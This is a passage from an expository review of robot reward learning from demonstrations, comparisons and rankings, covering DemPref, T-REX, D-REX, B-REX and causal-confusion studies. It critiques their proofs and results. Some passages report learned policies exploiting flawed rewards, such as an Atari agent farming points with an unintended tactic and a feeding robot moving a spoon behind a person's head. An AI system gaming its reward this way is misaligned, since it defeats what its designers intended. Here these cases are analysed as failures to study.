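### The hammer task and trials on a real arm

With only the benchmark's sparse reward, which marks success without guiding the robot towards it, the robot's success rate at hammering was 61% in Ni and colleagues' table and 67% in their text. They attribute the shortfall to the robot striking with the handle. Eureka reached 33% on the task and CoRe 98%. These figures do not show how often each policy used the hammer's head, and it is unclear from the paper whether driving the nail in with the handle counts as a success.

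The benchmark's dense reward, a carefully engineered formula, achieved 97.3% on the same hammer task, so CoRe's advantage is that nobody had to write that formula.

The researchers also ran policies on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. They rebuilt five tasks in simulation to match the real equipment, trained new policies there and transferred them to the arm without further training. A camera tracked the objects' positions using markers attached to them. Each method had 20 attempts at each task.

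| Task | CoRe in simulation | CoRe on the UR5 | Best other method on the UR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-open (success) | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Dial-turn (success) | 75% | 70% | 45% |
| Hammer (success) | 90% | 80% | 35% |
| Fold-cloth (position error) | 2.1 cm | 3.2 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Straighten-rope (completion) | 90% | 84% | 73% |

CoRe's largest lead was on the hammer task, where it succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts and the next best method succeeded in 7. Eureka never succeeded, either on the arm or in the matching simulation. On drawer-open, CoRe led the next best method by only two attempts. All the other methods in these trials also got their rewards or labels from language or vision-language models. The trials did not include a policy trained on an engineer-written reward for the same equipment.

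## Refining a reward inferred from demonstrations

A base reward can also come from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning, and comparisons can then refine it. Nobody has to write the reward as a formula, but the most closely studied method still needs an engineer to list the features that might matter.

### What demonstrations and comparisons each provide

A single demonstration can show a robot arm where a hammer is, which end to grip and where to strike. But it mixes what the person wants with what they could manage. Soft taps may be what they want or only the best they could do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points to people's cognitive limits, as well as the difficulty of steering the arm, as obstacles to demonstrating well.

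A comparison can settle this, because the robot performs both versions and the person only has to choose between them. But each answer gives little information, so learning everything from comparisons takes many questions, and a demonstration would have made most of the answers obvious.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, noticed that comparison-based methods are usually slow to find the rough region containing the true reward, but then converge on it quickly. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to find the region and comparisons to locate the reward within it. Bıyık and colleagues later improved how DemPref chooses its questions.

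### DemPref step by step

DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let Φ(τ) be the feature totals over a trajectory τ, and w the list of weights, scaled so that its length is at most 1. The return is then R(τ) = w · Φ(τ), and only w is unknown. DemPref keeps a belief b(w), which gives a probability to every possible list of weights, and updates it as follows:

1. The belief starts out uniform.
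2. The person gives one or more demonstrations. The belief becomes b(w) ∝ exp(β × w · Φ(demonstrations)), where Φ(demonstrations) adds up the features of all of them. The number β sets how far the robot trusts the demonstrator. Bıyık and colleagues mostly used 0.02.
3. The program picks the pair of trajectories that it expects to be most informative, and the robot shows them.
4. The person chooses one. For each w, the program multiplies b(w) by the probability that someone with those weights would have made this choice, using the Bradley-Terry model. It then rescales the belief so that the probabilities add up to 1.
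5. The program returns to the third step until no question is worth its cost.

The formula in the second step is approximate because it does not divide by the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory the person could have shown. This sum depends on w, so leaving it out can distort the belief. For example, if every possible trajectory scores 5 on some feature, a demonstration provides no information about that feature's weight, but the formula still shifts the belief towards higher weights. When β is small, an engineer can remove most of this error by centring each feature so that an average trajectory scores zero.

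### An example with two sets of weights

Suppose the person mainly wants either to keep the blows soft or to drive the nail in quickly, and the belief starts at 50/50. The person then guides the arm through a series of soft taps. These taps are three times as likely under the "soft" weights as under the other weights, so the belief moves to 75/25 in favor of soft blows.

Next, the robot shows a series of soft taps and a firm swing. Someone with the soft weights would choose the swing with probability 0.1, and someone with the quick weights would choose it with probability 0.9. The person chooses the swing, and the program multiplies:

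soft: 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075
quick: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225

Dividing both by their sum, 0.3, gives 25/75. One answer has reversed the robot's belief, because the answer favours the quick weights by nine to one and the demonstration favoured the soft ones by only three to one. The demonstration still has some influence, since without it the belief would be 10/90.

### Choosing the next question

The original DemPref selected pairs of clips to show the person using a rule called volume removal, which favors pairs for which the person's answer is hard to predict. An answer can be hard to predict because the robot's estimate of what the person wants is uncertain, or because the two clips are so alike that the person has no preference. Volume removal does not distinguish between these cases. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same clip twice is an optimal question under this rule, although the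 answer provides no information.

They replaced it with information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

In the example, the robot expects the person to choose the swing with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, so its uncertainty about the answer is 0.88 bits. A person with either set of weights gives the less likely answer 10% of the time, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain even if the robot knew the weights. The answer is therefore expected to provide 0.41 bits of information about the weights. With two identical clips, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the expected gain is zero. Volume removal would select the identical pair anyway, because it scores that pair at 0.5 and the informative pair at 0.42.

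### When to stop asking

The designer also assigns each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, in the same units as the information gain. DemPref stops when every remaining question would yield less information than its penalty.

Suppose the robot can only ask the person to choose between a soft tap and a firm swing, and asks only when it expects to gain more than 0.2 bits. When its belief is 75/25, the expected gain is 0.41 bits, so it asks. If the person chooses the swing, the belief moves to 25/75, where the expected gain is again 0.41 bits, so the robot repeats the question. If the person chooses the swing again, the belief moves to about 4/96, the expected gain falls to 0.08 bits and the robot stops. The model treats both answers as independent evidence about the weights, which is a weakness because a person who sees the same two clips twice will probably just give the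 same answer.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that their stopping rule is optimal, but the proof considers only lists of questions fixed in advance. A robot that uses each answer to choose the next question can sometimes gain by continuing. For example, the person might care about either grip or noise, with equal probability, and have one of two opposite tastes in whichever it is. Three questions are available:

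- A question about grip gains 0.5 bits, because it reveals the person's taste if grip matters and gets a random answer otherwise.
- A question about noise also gains 0.5 bits, for the same reason.
- A question about which of the two matters, if people answer it correctly 89% of the time, gains 0.5 bits as well.

After the last of these, a question about the more likely topic gains 0.89 bits, bringing the total for the two questions to 1.39. With a penalty of 0.6 bits per question, the pair is worth asking because 1.39 exceeds the combined penalty of 1.2. But the rule stops before the first question because that question gains only 0.5 bits, less than its penalty.

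In simulation, the rule ended sessions close to the best point on all four tasks. Bıyık and colleagues set the cost using 100 simulated users, then tested it on 100 others.

### Whether demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues also prove a theorem about order. It states that a robot that collects demonstrations before asking questions learns at least as much about the weights as one that does the reverse. The proof has three steps:

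1. In either order, the total information is the information in the demonstrations plus whatever the answers add to it.
2. A robot that already has the demonstrations chooses questions that add the most to them.
3. Its questions therefore add at least as much as the questions it would have chosen without the demonstrations.

This works for a single question, but with several the second step fails because DemPref is greedy. It picks the question with the largest immediate gain, without accounting for how that choice affects the gain from later questions. The proof assumes the resulting sequence is the best possible one, which greedy selection doesn't guarantee.

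A small example shows that the order can matter in the opposite direction. There are four equally likely sets of weights, so the robot has 2 bits to learn. It can ask any yes-or-no question that splits the four sets into two groups, and the person always answers correctly. A demonstration raises the probability of one set to 1/2 and lowers each of the others to 1/6. The table gives the total information, in bits, from the demonstration and the answers together.

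| Number of questions | Demonstration first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without a demonstration, the robot finds the right set with two questions. The first splits the four sets into two pairs, and the second splits the remaining pair. With the demonstration, the greedy choice is to ask first whether the favourite is right, because that gains a full bit of information, while an even split now gains only 0.92 bits. If the answer is no, three sets remain, and one more question can't always separate them.

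The theorem does hold for a robot that plans its whole sequence of questions optimally, since that robot could ask the same questions it would have asked without the demonstration. But finding the optimal sequence is computationally intractable in general, so DemPref chooses questions greedily. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that choosing questions greedily by information gain has no theoretical guarantee.

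The theorem also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration at any time. In practice, someone who has just watched 15 pairs of clips may have a clearer idea of what to demonstrate.

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether demonstrations should come before or after preference questions in four simulated tasks, with 100 random sets of true weights for each. Each simulated user gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but the differences were small, and the researchers used only one demonstration because more would have made them even smaller. The demonstration was also the best of a large set of trajectories under the true reward, so it could not mislead the robot. The experiment supports starting with demonstrations as a sensible habit. This order is also convenient, since a person can record demonstrations before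 the robot is ready to ask questions.

### How many answers a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues tested the original DemPref on a driving simulator, a lunar lander and a simulated Fetch mobile robot, which has a seven-jointed arm. The Fetch had to reach a goal while keeping its arm low and away from a box. They scored each run by the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

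With one demonstration and 10 answers, DemPref reached a similarity that, without a demonstration, took 30 answers in the driving task, 35 with the lander and 20 with the Fetch. One demonstration saved 10 to 25 answers.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one for the lander and, early on, for driving, but worse for the Fetch. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the Fetch demonstrations. Several poor demonstrations lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the answers to preference questions then have to correct. The demonstrations came from a planning program that was given the true weights, so people's demonstrations might well do more damage.

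One remedy for a poor demonstration is to let the person reject it. In a variant of DemPref, each question shows the demonstration next to two new clips, and the person's favourite of the three takes the demonstration's place in the next question. In the driving task, 10 of these questions worked better than 25 ordinary ones when the initial demonstration was poor, but the benefit was smaller when it was good. Palan and colleagues also found that ranking three clips was as informative as picking the best of five.

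### User studies on a Fetch arm

Fifteen people, six of whom had experience in robotics, taught a real Fetch robot the same reaching task. Each used both a system that inferred a reward from five demonstrations and DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues had chosen these amounts because they worked about equally well in simulation. A standard algorithm trained a policy on each learned reward, and participants watched the real robot perform three trajectories per system in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

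Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not try to reach the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, and in one test layout the obstacle was closer to the robot than during teaching.

People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. At that rate, 15 questions mean more than 11 minutes of waiting. One participant also had trouble working out the question from the clips.

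These questions came from volume removal, which Bıyık and colleagues later compared with information gain. They tested 15 people on the driving task and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people on the real Fetch. Each participant answered 15 questions of each kind in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they could also more often tell the clips in those questions apart, and they preferred the final behaviour learned from information gain.

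The first study is good evidence that comparisons add something to demonstrations, because the people who taught the robot also judged the results. It had no group that used comparisons alone, so the evidence for what a demonstration adds comes from simulation. Neither study appears to have combined a demonstration with information-gain questions. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that these questions, although easy to answer, can lead people to think the robot hasn't learned something when it has.

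### When the list of features is incomplete

DemPref can only explain a person's choices in terms of the features it is given. If those features include the nail's depth and the noise but don't distinguish the hammer's head from its handle, DemPref will attribute a person's rejection of a handle strike to depth or noise.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid the list by training a neural network to compute the reward from the state. They convert all the person's feedback into comparisons:

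- For a demonstration, the program generates smooth random distortions of the recorded movement. The network learns to score the original above the distorted copies.
- For a correction, in which the person pushes the arm while it moves, the network learns to score the corrected stretch above the stretch it replaced and above distorted copies of itself.
- The person's own comparisons enter unchanged.

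The network minimises the sum of the three cross-entropy losses. An optimiser then computes the best trajectory directly, because letting an arm learn by trial and error next to a person would be slow and possibly unsafe. When it uses demonstrations, the method assumes that the person's movement is better than any similar movement. If the person could only manage soft taps, the network would learn to score soft taps above slightly firmer ones, and the comparisons would have to correct this.

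Mehta and Losey compared their method, a neural network given no features, with DemPref using 500 simulated users. Each user had random weights on three features and gave one demonstration and 10 comparisons. DemPref performed better than the network when it had all three features. When one was missing, DemPref got worse as the answers came in, because it interpreted them using only the two features it had, and it finished well behind the network.

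This result shows a limit to what DemPref can correct. It works well when the engineer has included every feature that matters and only the weights are uncertain. If the engineer has missed a feature, more comparisons can do harm, and neither the belief nor the stopping rule reveals the problem. An engineer could check whether the answers remain hard to predict as the belief narrows, which would suggest a missing feature.

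In another simulation, Mehta and Losey held the number of inputs at six and varied the mix. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to better behaviour than six inputs of only one or two kinds. Demonstrations with corrections also did better than demonstrations with comparisons. They attribute this to timing, since the person corrects the robot after seeing what it has learned so far.

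They then ran a study in which 15 people taught a Franka arm, five people for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the user, and scooping and pouring. The mixed method beat an inverse reinforcement learning method with six demonstrations on all three tasks, and participants rated it the best learner. The study doesn't show how much of this advantage came from the two comparisons, because the mixed method also used the corrections and a faster way of turning the reward into movement.

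### From Atari to fine-tuned rewards

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz and colleagues used neural networks to learn from both demonstrations and comparisons in video games. As Mehta and Losey describe the method, the agent first learned a policy by imitating demonstrations. People then compared clips of that policy, and a reward network learned from their answers. The demonstrations gave people reasonable play to judge from the beginning, but the reward came from the comparisons.

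Mehta and Losey tested a version of this method with two demonstrations and four comparisons, and it did poorly. That is very little data for training a reward network from scratch. Palan and colleagues had earlier rejected the Atari approach for physical robots because data from people controlling the robots is difficult and expensive to obtain.

The demonstrations can also shape the reward directly. The designer trains a reward network on them and then continues training it on comparisons (fine-tuning). This resembles DemPref with a neural network in place of the weights, but fine-tuning can overwrite what the network learned from the demonstrations. DemPref keeps that information because it multiplies each new answer into a belief that still contains the demonstrations.

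Cao and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to infer a reward for the Button-press task from Meta-World. AIRL trains a discriminator to tell demonstrated steps from the policy's own, and rewards the policy for steps that the discriminator mistakes for demonstrated ones. The trained discriminator then supplies the inferred reward. When they fine-tuned this reward on comparisons, the arm's success rate levelled off at 20%, but it reached 100% when they kept the reward fixed and trained a residual on the comparisons to add to it.

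To find out why, Cao and colleagues measured the gradient in the fine-tuned network, which indicates how strongly training is changing the network. The gradient fell almost to zero as soon as training switched from demonstrations to comparisons, so the reward stopped changing. They attribute this to the switch itself, because the two losses produce gradients that differ in size and direction.

That explanation is incomplete. If a reward confidently ranks two clips in the wrong order, the cross-entropy loss should produce a large gradient. A gradient near zero may mean that the network had saturated during pre-training, with its outputs so close to their limits that small parameter changes barely changed them. In that case, rescaling the network before fine-tuning might solve the problem, but the researchers do not report trying it. They also describe the pre-training loss as a mean squared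 error, although AIRL normally trains its discriminator as a classifier, so it is unclear which pre-training method failed. The result shows that fine-tuning can fail badly, but it comes from a single task.

A designer can avoid the switch by freezing the inferred reward, as Cao and colleagues do, or by training on demonstrations and comparisons together, as Mehta and Losey do. Freezing keeps the demonstrations' mistakes along with their guidance, so the residual has to cancel those mistakes. Joint training can revise the whole reward, but the designer has to decide how much weight to give each kind of feedback.

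### Mixed results from a fine-tuning study

*Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Bǎtrîneanu, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tested whether fine-tuning reduces the number of comparisons a learner needs. It used AIRL to learn a reward and a policy from demonstrations, then used comparisons to continue training both. The tests were on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Pendulum. Programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers, and some demonstrations were deliberately made imperfect by mixing in random actions.

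Bǎtrîneanu calls the results promising but found that they depended strongly on the environment and on the number and nature of the demonstrations. Fine-tuning therefore does not always fail as it did on Button-press. Since the learner started with both an inferred reward and an already trained policy, any reduction in the comparisons needed could have come from either. A policy that already balances the pole gives the judge more useful clips to compare, even if the inferred reward is poor.

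### How a fixed demonstration-derived base performs

Cao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed base reward: simple written formulas, code from GPT-5, and rewards inferred by AIRL. All three led to faster learning than PEBBLE, which has no base reward. On the four Meta-World tasks where the learner had access to object positions, the inferred reward performed slightly worse than the other two. Cao and colleagues suggest that incomplete demonstrations keep the policy close to what the demonstrator did and so limit exploration.

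The ranking was different on other tasks. On Quadruped-walk, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk forward, the inferred base led to higher returns, but they varied more between runs. On two tasks with camera images, the inferred base did best and came close to training on the true reward. Part of this advantage came from the image-processing network that AIRL had trained. When Cao and colleagues gave the same network to the other methods, the written and language-model bases improved and sometimes overtook the inferred base, though the inferred base still learned faster. PEBBLE did poorly even with this network.

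The inferred base was also less reliable when answers came in small batches. The demonstrations cover only part of what the robot might do, so the inferred reward gives little guidance elsewhere, and the residual has to learn more from fewer answers. The written and language-model bases kept success rates of 85% or more under all the reduced schedules, whereas PEBBLE's fell below 60% with 5 answers at a time instead of the usual 50, or with 50 every 20,000 steps instead of every 5,000.

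The gap widened when the teacher gave wrong answers. The table shows final success rates on Button-press, in percent. The "noisy" teacher sampled its answers from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the other two teachers flipped some of their answers at random. The "no base" row shows PEBBLE for the noisy teacher and another method, MRN, for the other two. Training runs with those two teachers were also longer.

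| Base reward | Noisy on close pairs | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Written formula | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Language model | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The inferred base always performed better than no base, but it was the weakest of the three bases with every faulty teacher. When 10% of the teacher's answers were wrong, its success rate was about half that of the other two. The button-press task may favor the written formula, and demonstrations should help more on tasks that are hard to describe with a formula, such as swinging a hammer well.

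The quality of the demonstrations makes these results harder to apply to human demonstrators. Cao and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and recorded 50 demonstrations from it for each task with object positions, so the demonstrator had none of the difficulties people have with robot arms. They then ran AIRL for a million steps and kept a reward from a point when AIRL had reached 100% success in evaluation, presumably measured on the policy it trained alongside the reward. If so, an engineer at that stage would already have a policy that did the task every time and would not need 5,000 comparisons.

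The experiment therefore tests whether a good inferred reward speeds up the training of a new policy, not whether comparisons can repair a reward inferred from clumsy demonstrations, such as soft taps from someone who wanted a firm swing. The Fetch study comes closer to testing that kind of repair, but it used a few known features rather than a neural network.

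## Learning a reward from ranked, imperfect demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning would turn a set of recorded soft hammer taps into a reward for soft taps. Ranking the same recordings also indicates how to improve on them. If firmer taps rank above softer ones, a reward that increases with the force of the blow fits the ranking, and it gives a full swing a higher score than any recorded tap.

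Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, distinguish a reward that justifies the demonstrations from one that explains their ranking. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so it justifies any demonstration but can't explain why one ranks above another.

### T-REX

Their method is called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX:

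1. A judge ranks the recordings from worst to best. The recordings only have to show states, not the demonstrator's actions.
2. The program repeatedly picks two recordings, cuts a short clip from each and labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as the better one.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to each state. The program trains it on the labelled clips with the same cross-entropy loss as PEBBLE.
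4. PPO trains a policy on the learned reward.

Cutting a few recordings into clips produces thousands of training examples, though some labels are wrong because a poor run can contain a good stretch. Twelve recordings form only 66 pairs, so the judge has far less work than in PEBBLE. The judge also finishes before the policy starts training, so they never see what the policy does with the learned reward.

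Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. They recorded demonstrations from a partly trained policy at intervals as it improved, then ranked them by true reward. The table gives the distance each robot travelled.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 runs | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
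| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned reward followed the true reward only loosely, and better demonstrations did not help.

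In the best-known robot results for T-REX, the robots trained on the learned reward plus the benchmark's own penalty on large joint torques, which an engineer had written. The penalty by itself did not make the robots move forward.

In eight Atari games, with 12 ranked recordings each, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven and more than doubled its score in four. These scores come from the best of three training runs. In Q\*bert, the policy scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, although the learned reward predicted the true score poorly. The policy had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge, a tactic that appeared in none of the recordings. Outscoring the demonstrator therefore does not always show that the reward captured the demonstrator's intent.

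Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with human demonstrations and human rankings. When it learned from recordings of novice players in five games, ranked by true score, it beat the best player in three. In another test, crowd workers compared the program's recordings in pairs, with six votes per pair. The majority vote agreed with the true score on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

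### D-REX

Ranking takes effort, and a person may have only one recording, or several that are equally good. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) presents D-REX, a method that produces a ranking without a human judge. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions (behavioural cloning). It then runs this policy many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks the runs with less noise higher. T-REX learns a reward from that ranking. On the simulated robots, D-REX generated 100 ranked runs at 20 levels of noise from one demonstration.

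The paper also argues that even a perfect demonstration may reveal little about the reward. It proves that in some tasks an inferred reward can make the expert's policy optimal yet give equal scores to two other policies, one far worse than the other. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a perfect hammer blow and nothing for anything else. An expert's demonstrations fit this reward exactly, but it gives the same score to a blow that drives the nail halfway and a blow that lands on someone's hand. A robot that can't yet manage the perfect blow therefore gets no guidance about which failure to avoid. Ranking the three blows from best to worst rules out this reward, because it scores the two failures equally.

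If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each randomly chosen comparison removes about half of the remaining candidate rewards, so seven remove about 99%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw comparisons at random like this in practice. Comparisons between recordings overlap heavily, so the 66 pairs from 12 recordings narrow the candidates much less than 66 random comparisons would.

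Another theorem gives a condition that guarantees a policy will beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than

(difference in feature totals between the learned policy and the best policy) + 2 × (largest error in the learned reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a learned reward that is off by at most 0.01 in any state adds 2 to the demonstrator's required shortfall, so a bad demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one. The error bound must cover every state, including those that no recording visited, where rankings can't be used to check the learned reward.

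D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again judged by the best of its three training runs. On HalfCheetah it raised the return from 188 to 973. On Hopper it reached 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration. But its Hopper runs varied widely, and GAIL, a standard imitation method, averaged 2,700.

Adding noise can only show what the demonstrator does consistently. If the person always strikes the nail with the hammer's handle, the clone will too, and the noisy copies will do it less reliably, so the learned reward will favour handle strikes. D-REX has no judge who could correct this by ranking a clumsy blow with the head above a neat one with the handle.

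### Table tennis and ultrasound scanning

Rankings also discard how much better one run is than another. Given three runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise, the middle run should score almost as well as the clean one, but the loss depends only on their order, so it would be the same if the middle run had 50% noise. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove that if training can set the middle run's total predicted reward freely, the loss is lowest when that total is exactly halfway between the other two.

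An alternative, self-supervised reward regression, starts with a reward and a policy that AIRL infers from the demonstrations. It adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the inferred reward and fits an S-shaped curve relating score to noise. It then trains a new network to learn a reward whose total over each run matches the curve, so the network learns from numerical targets instead of comparisons.

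On three simulated robots, policies trained with Chen and colleagues' method earned roughly twice the true return of D-REX's policies. However, the researchers trained five rewards with each method and used the true reward to pick the best one, which an engineer without access to the true reward could not do.

They also ran the method on a physical Sawyer arm playing table tennis. A person guided the arm by hand through five weak topspin strokes. The learned policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations. The abstract also reports 40% more topspin, but they measured spin only indirectly, through the ball's downward acceleration, which includes gravity and rose by 14%. These averages cover ten successful strokes. The policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy from AIRL alone. The trial is good evidence that a physical robot can outperform its demonstrator,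 but it didn't involve any human comparisons of strokes.

The order of images within a demonstration can also supply a ranking. Someone searching for a tumour with an ultrasound probe spends most of the scan looking in the wrong places. The common maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning tends to assign high reward to whatever appears often. In *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020) instead assume that later images in a scan are usually better than earlier ones. They fit a reward to pairs of images with the Bradley-Terry formula, which tolerates occasional pairs where the later image is worse.

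In a grid world where the demonstrator first had to search for the target, this approach achieved an average return of 7.42, compared with 3.31 for the maximum-entropy method. When the demonstrator went straight to the target, the two performed about equally, with returns of 9.51 and 9.58. Burke and colleagues then applied the approach to an autonomous scanner that searches for a tumour-like mass in an artificial body, and report that it improved on maximum-entropy methods there too.

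### Two rewards that fit the same ranking

Anything that changes steadily over a demonstration can explain a ranking by time, and a person's ranking can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose someone ranks three runs of a hammering robot, and in the better runs the robot both drives the nail further and keeps going for longer. A reward of 1 point for each centimetre the nail moves could explain this ranking, but so could a reward of 0.1 points for each second the run lasts.

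| Run | Nail moves | Time | Distance reward | Time reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked worst | 1 cm | 10 s | 1 | 1 |
| Ranked middle | 2 cm | 20 s | 2 | 2 |
| Ranked best | 3 cm | 30 s | 3 | 3 |
| New: drives the nail fully | 5 cm | 12 s | 5 | 1.2 |
| New: holds the hammer still | 0 cm | 60 s | 0 | 6 |

Both rewards order the three ranked runs correctly, and both have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.25. Ranking more runs of the same kind would not distinguish the two rewards. But a robot trained on the distance reward learns to drive the nail in, while one trained on the time reward learns to stand still.

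A network might also learn a mixture of the two rewards. With half weight on each, driving the nail fully would earn 3.1 and standing still for a minute would earn 3.0. If the run ends when the nail is in, the robot would earn more by standing still for 65 seconds than by driving the nail.

T-REX usually compares clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't determine any constant reward per second, as with a residual. In most of the Atari games, the program also started the better run's clip at the same point in the game as the other clip or later, which favours anything that changes as a game goes on. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner.

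An engineer who suspects that the network relies on the clock can remove the clock from its inputs. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from their network for a similar reason. This only works for cues that the engineer has thought of.

### Keeping many possible rewards

Another response is to keep every reward that fits the ranking, as DemPref does with its belief over weights. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extended this to video games with Bayesian REX, or B-REX. A neural network first learns 64 features from the recordings, through tasks such as predicting the next image and judging which recording ranks higher. The program then freezes the features and draws many sets of weights for them, favouring those that make the ranking likely under the Bradley-Terry model. It can draw 100,000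 sets in about five minutes on a laptop, because it can check each one without training a policy.

Brown and colleagues compared B-REX with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) on 100 random grid worlds with four known features. Bayesian IRL also keeps a distribution over rewards, but it assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal. They measured policy loss, the difference in true return between the best policy and the one each method produced. With 20 ranked demonstrations, the loss was 0.006 for B-REX and 3.078 for Bayesian IRL.

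The demonstrations in that test were random walks, which the older method treated as good behaviour. A version given the best and worst runs, labelled good and bad, did better, with a loss of 0.84 at best. When all 20 demonstrations were optimal, the older method had a lower loss (0.009) than B-REX (0.034), which had to add random runs to create comparisons. A ranking is therefore most useful when the demonstrations are poor.

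In the game Beam Rider, longer recordings had higher scores, much like the hammering runs above. Brown and colleagues wrote a policy that did nothing until the game timed out and scored it under the whole distribution of rewards. They did the same for Breakout and also scored a Breakout policy trained on the single most probable reward. The cautious prediction for a policy is the score that only 5% of the sampled rewards' predictions fall below.

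| Game and policy | Average prediction | Cautious prediction | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the average prediction favoured doing nothing, and the cautious prediction revealed this error. In Breakout, the cautious prediction wrongly ranked the trained policy below doing nothing. The policy played far better than any demonstration, so estimates of its performance varied across the sampled rewards, which lowered the cautious prediction.

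The researchers fixed this by adding one run of each policy to the ranking, with the trained policy at the top and the idle one at the bottom, and drawing new weights. The cautious predictions changed to 289 for the trained policy and −13.5 for the idle one. A few judgements about what the learned reward produced resolved an ambiguity in the original ranking. PEBBLE's repeated rounds of comparisons serve the same purpose.

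### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in its training data but does not make the behaviour good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when the model is learning a reward. After the early successes with rankings, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied how often reward confusion occurs and why.

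They used three simulated tasks, which were moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get runs of varied quality, they added noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does, but they used the true reward to label the better run in every pair. For each task, 324 runs gave 52,326 comparisons. The table shows how well the learned reward predicted comparisons between new runs, and how often a policy trained on it succeeded.

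| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it higher than the policy trained on the true reward. The training algorithm had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the fault was in the reward itself.

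The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the recorded runs the spoon approached from the front, so "further back is better" fitted the data as well as "closer to the mouth is better". The reaching arm folded up and spun because fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the recordings. In both cases, training pushed the policy into situations that the comparisons did not cover, where the learned reward was wrong. Checking only the accuracy on new comparisons would not have revealed the problem.

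Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

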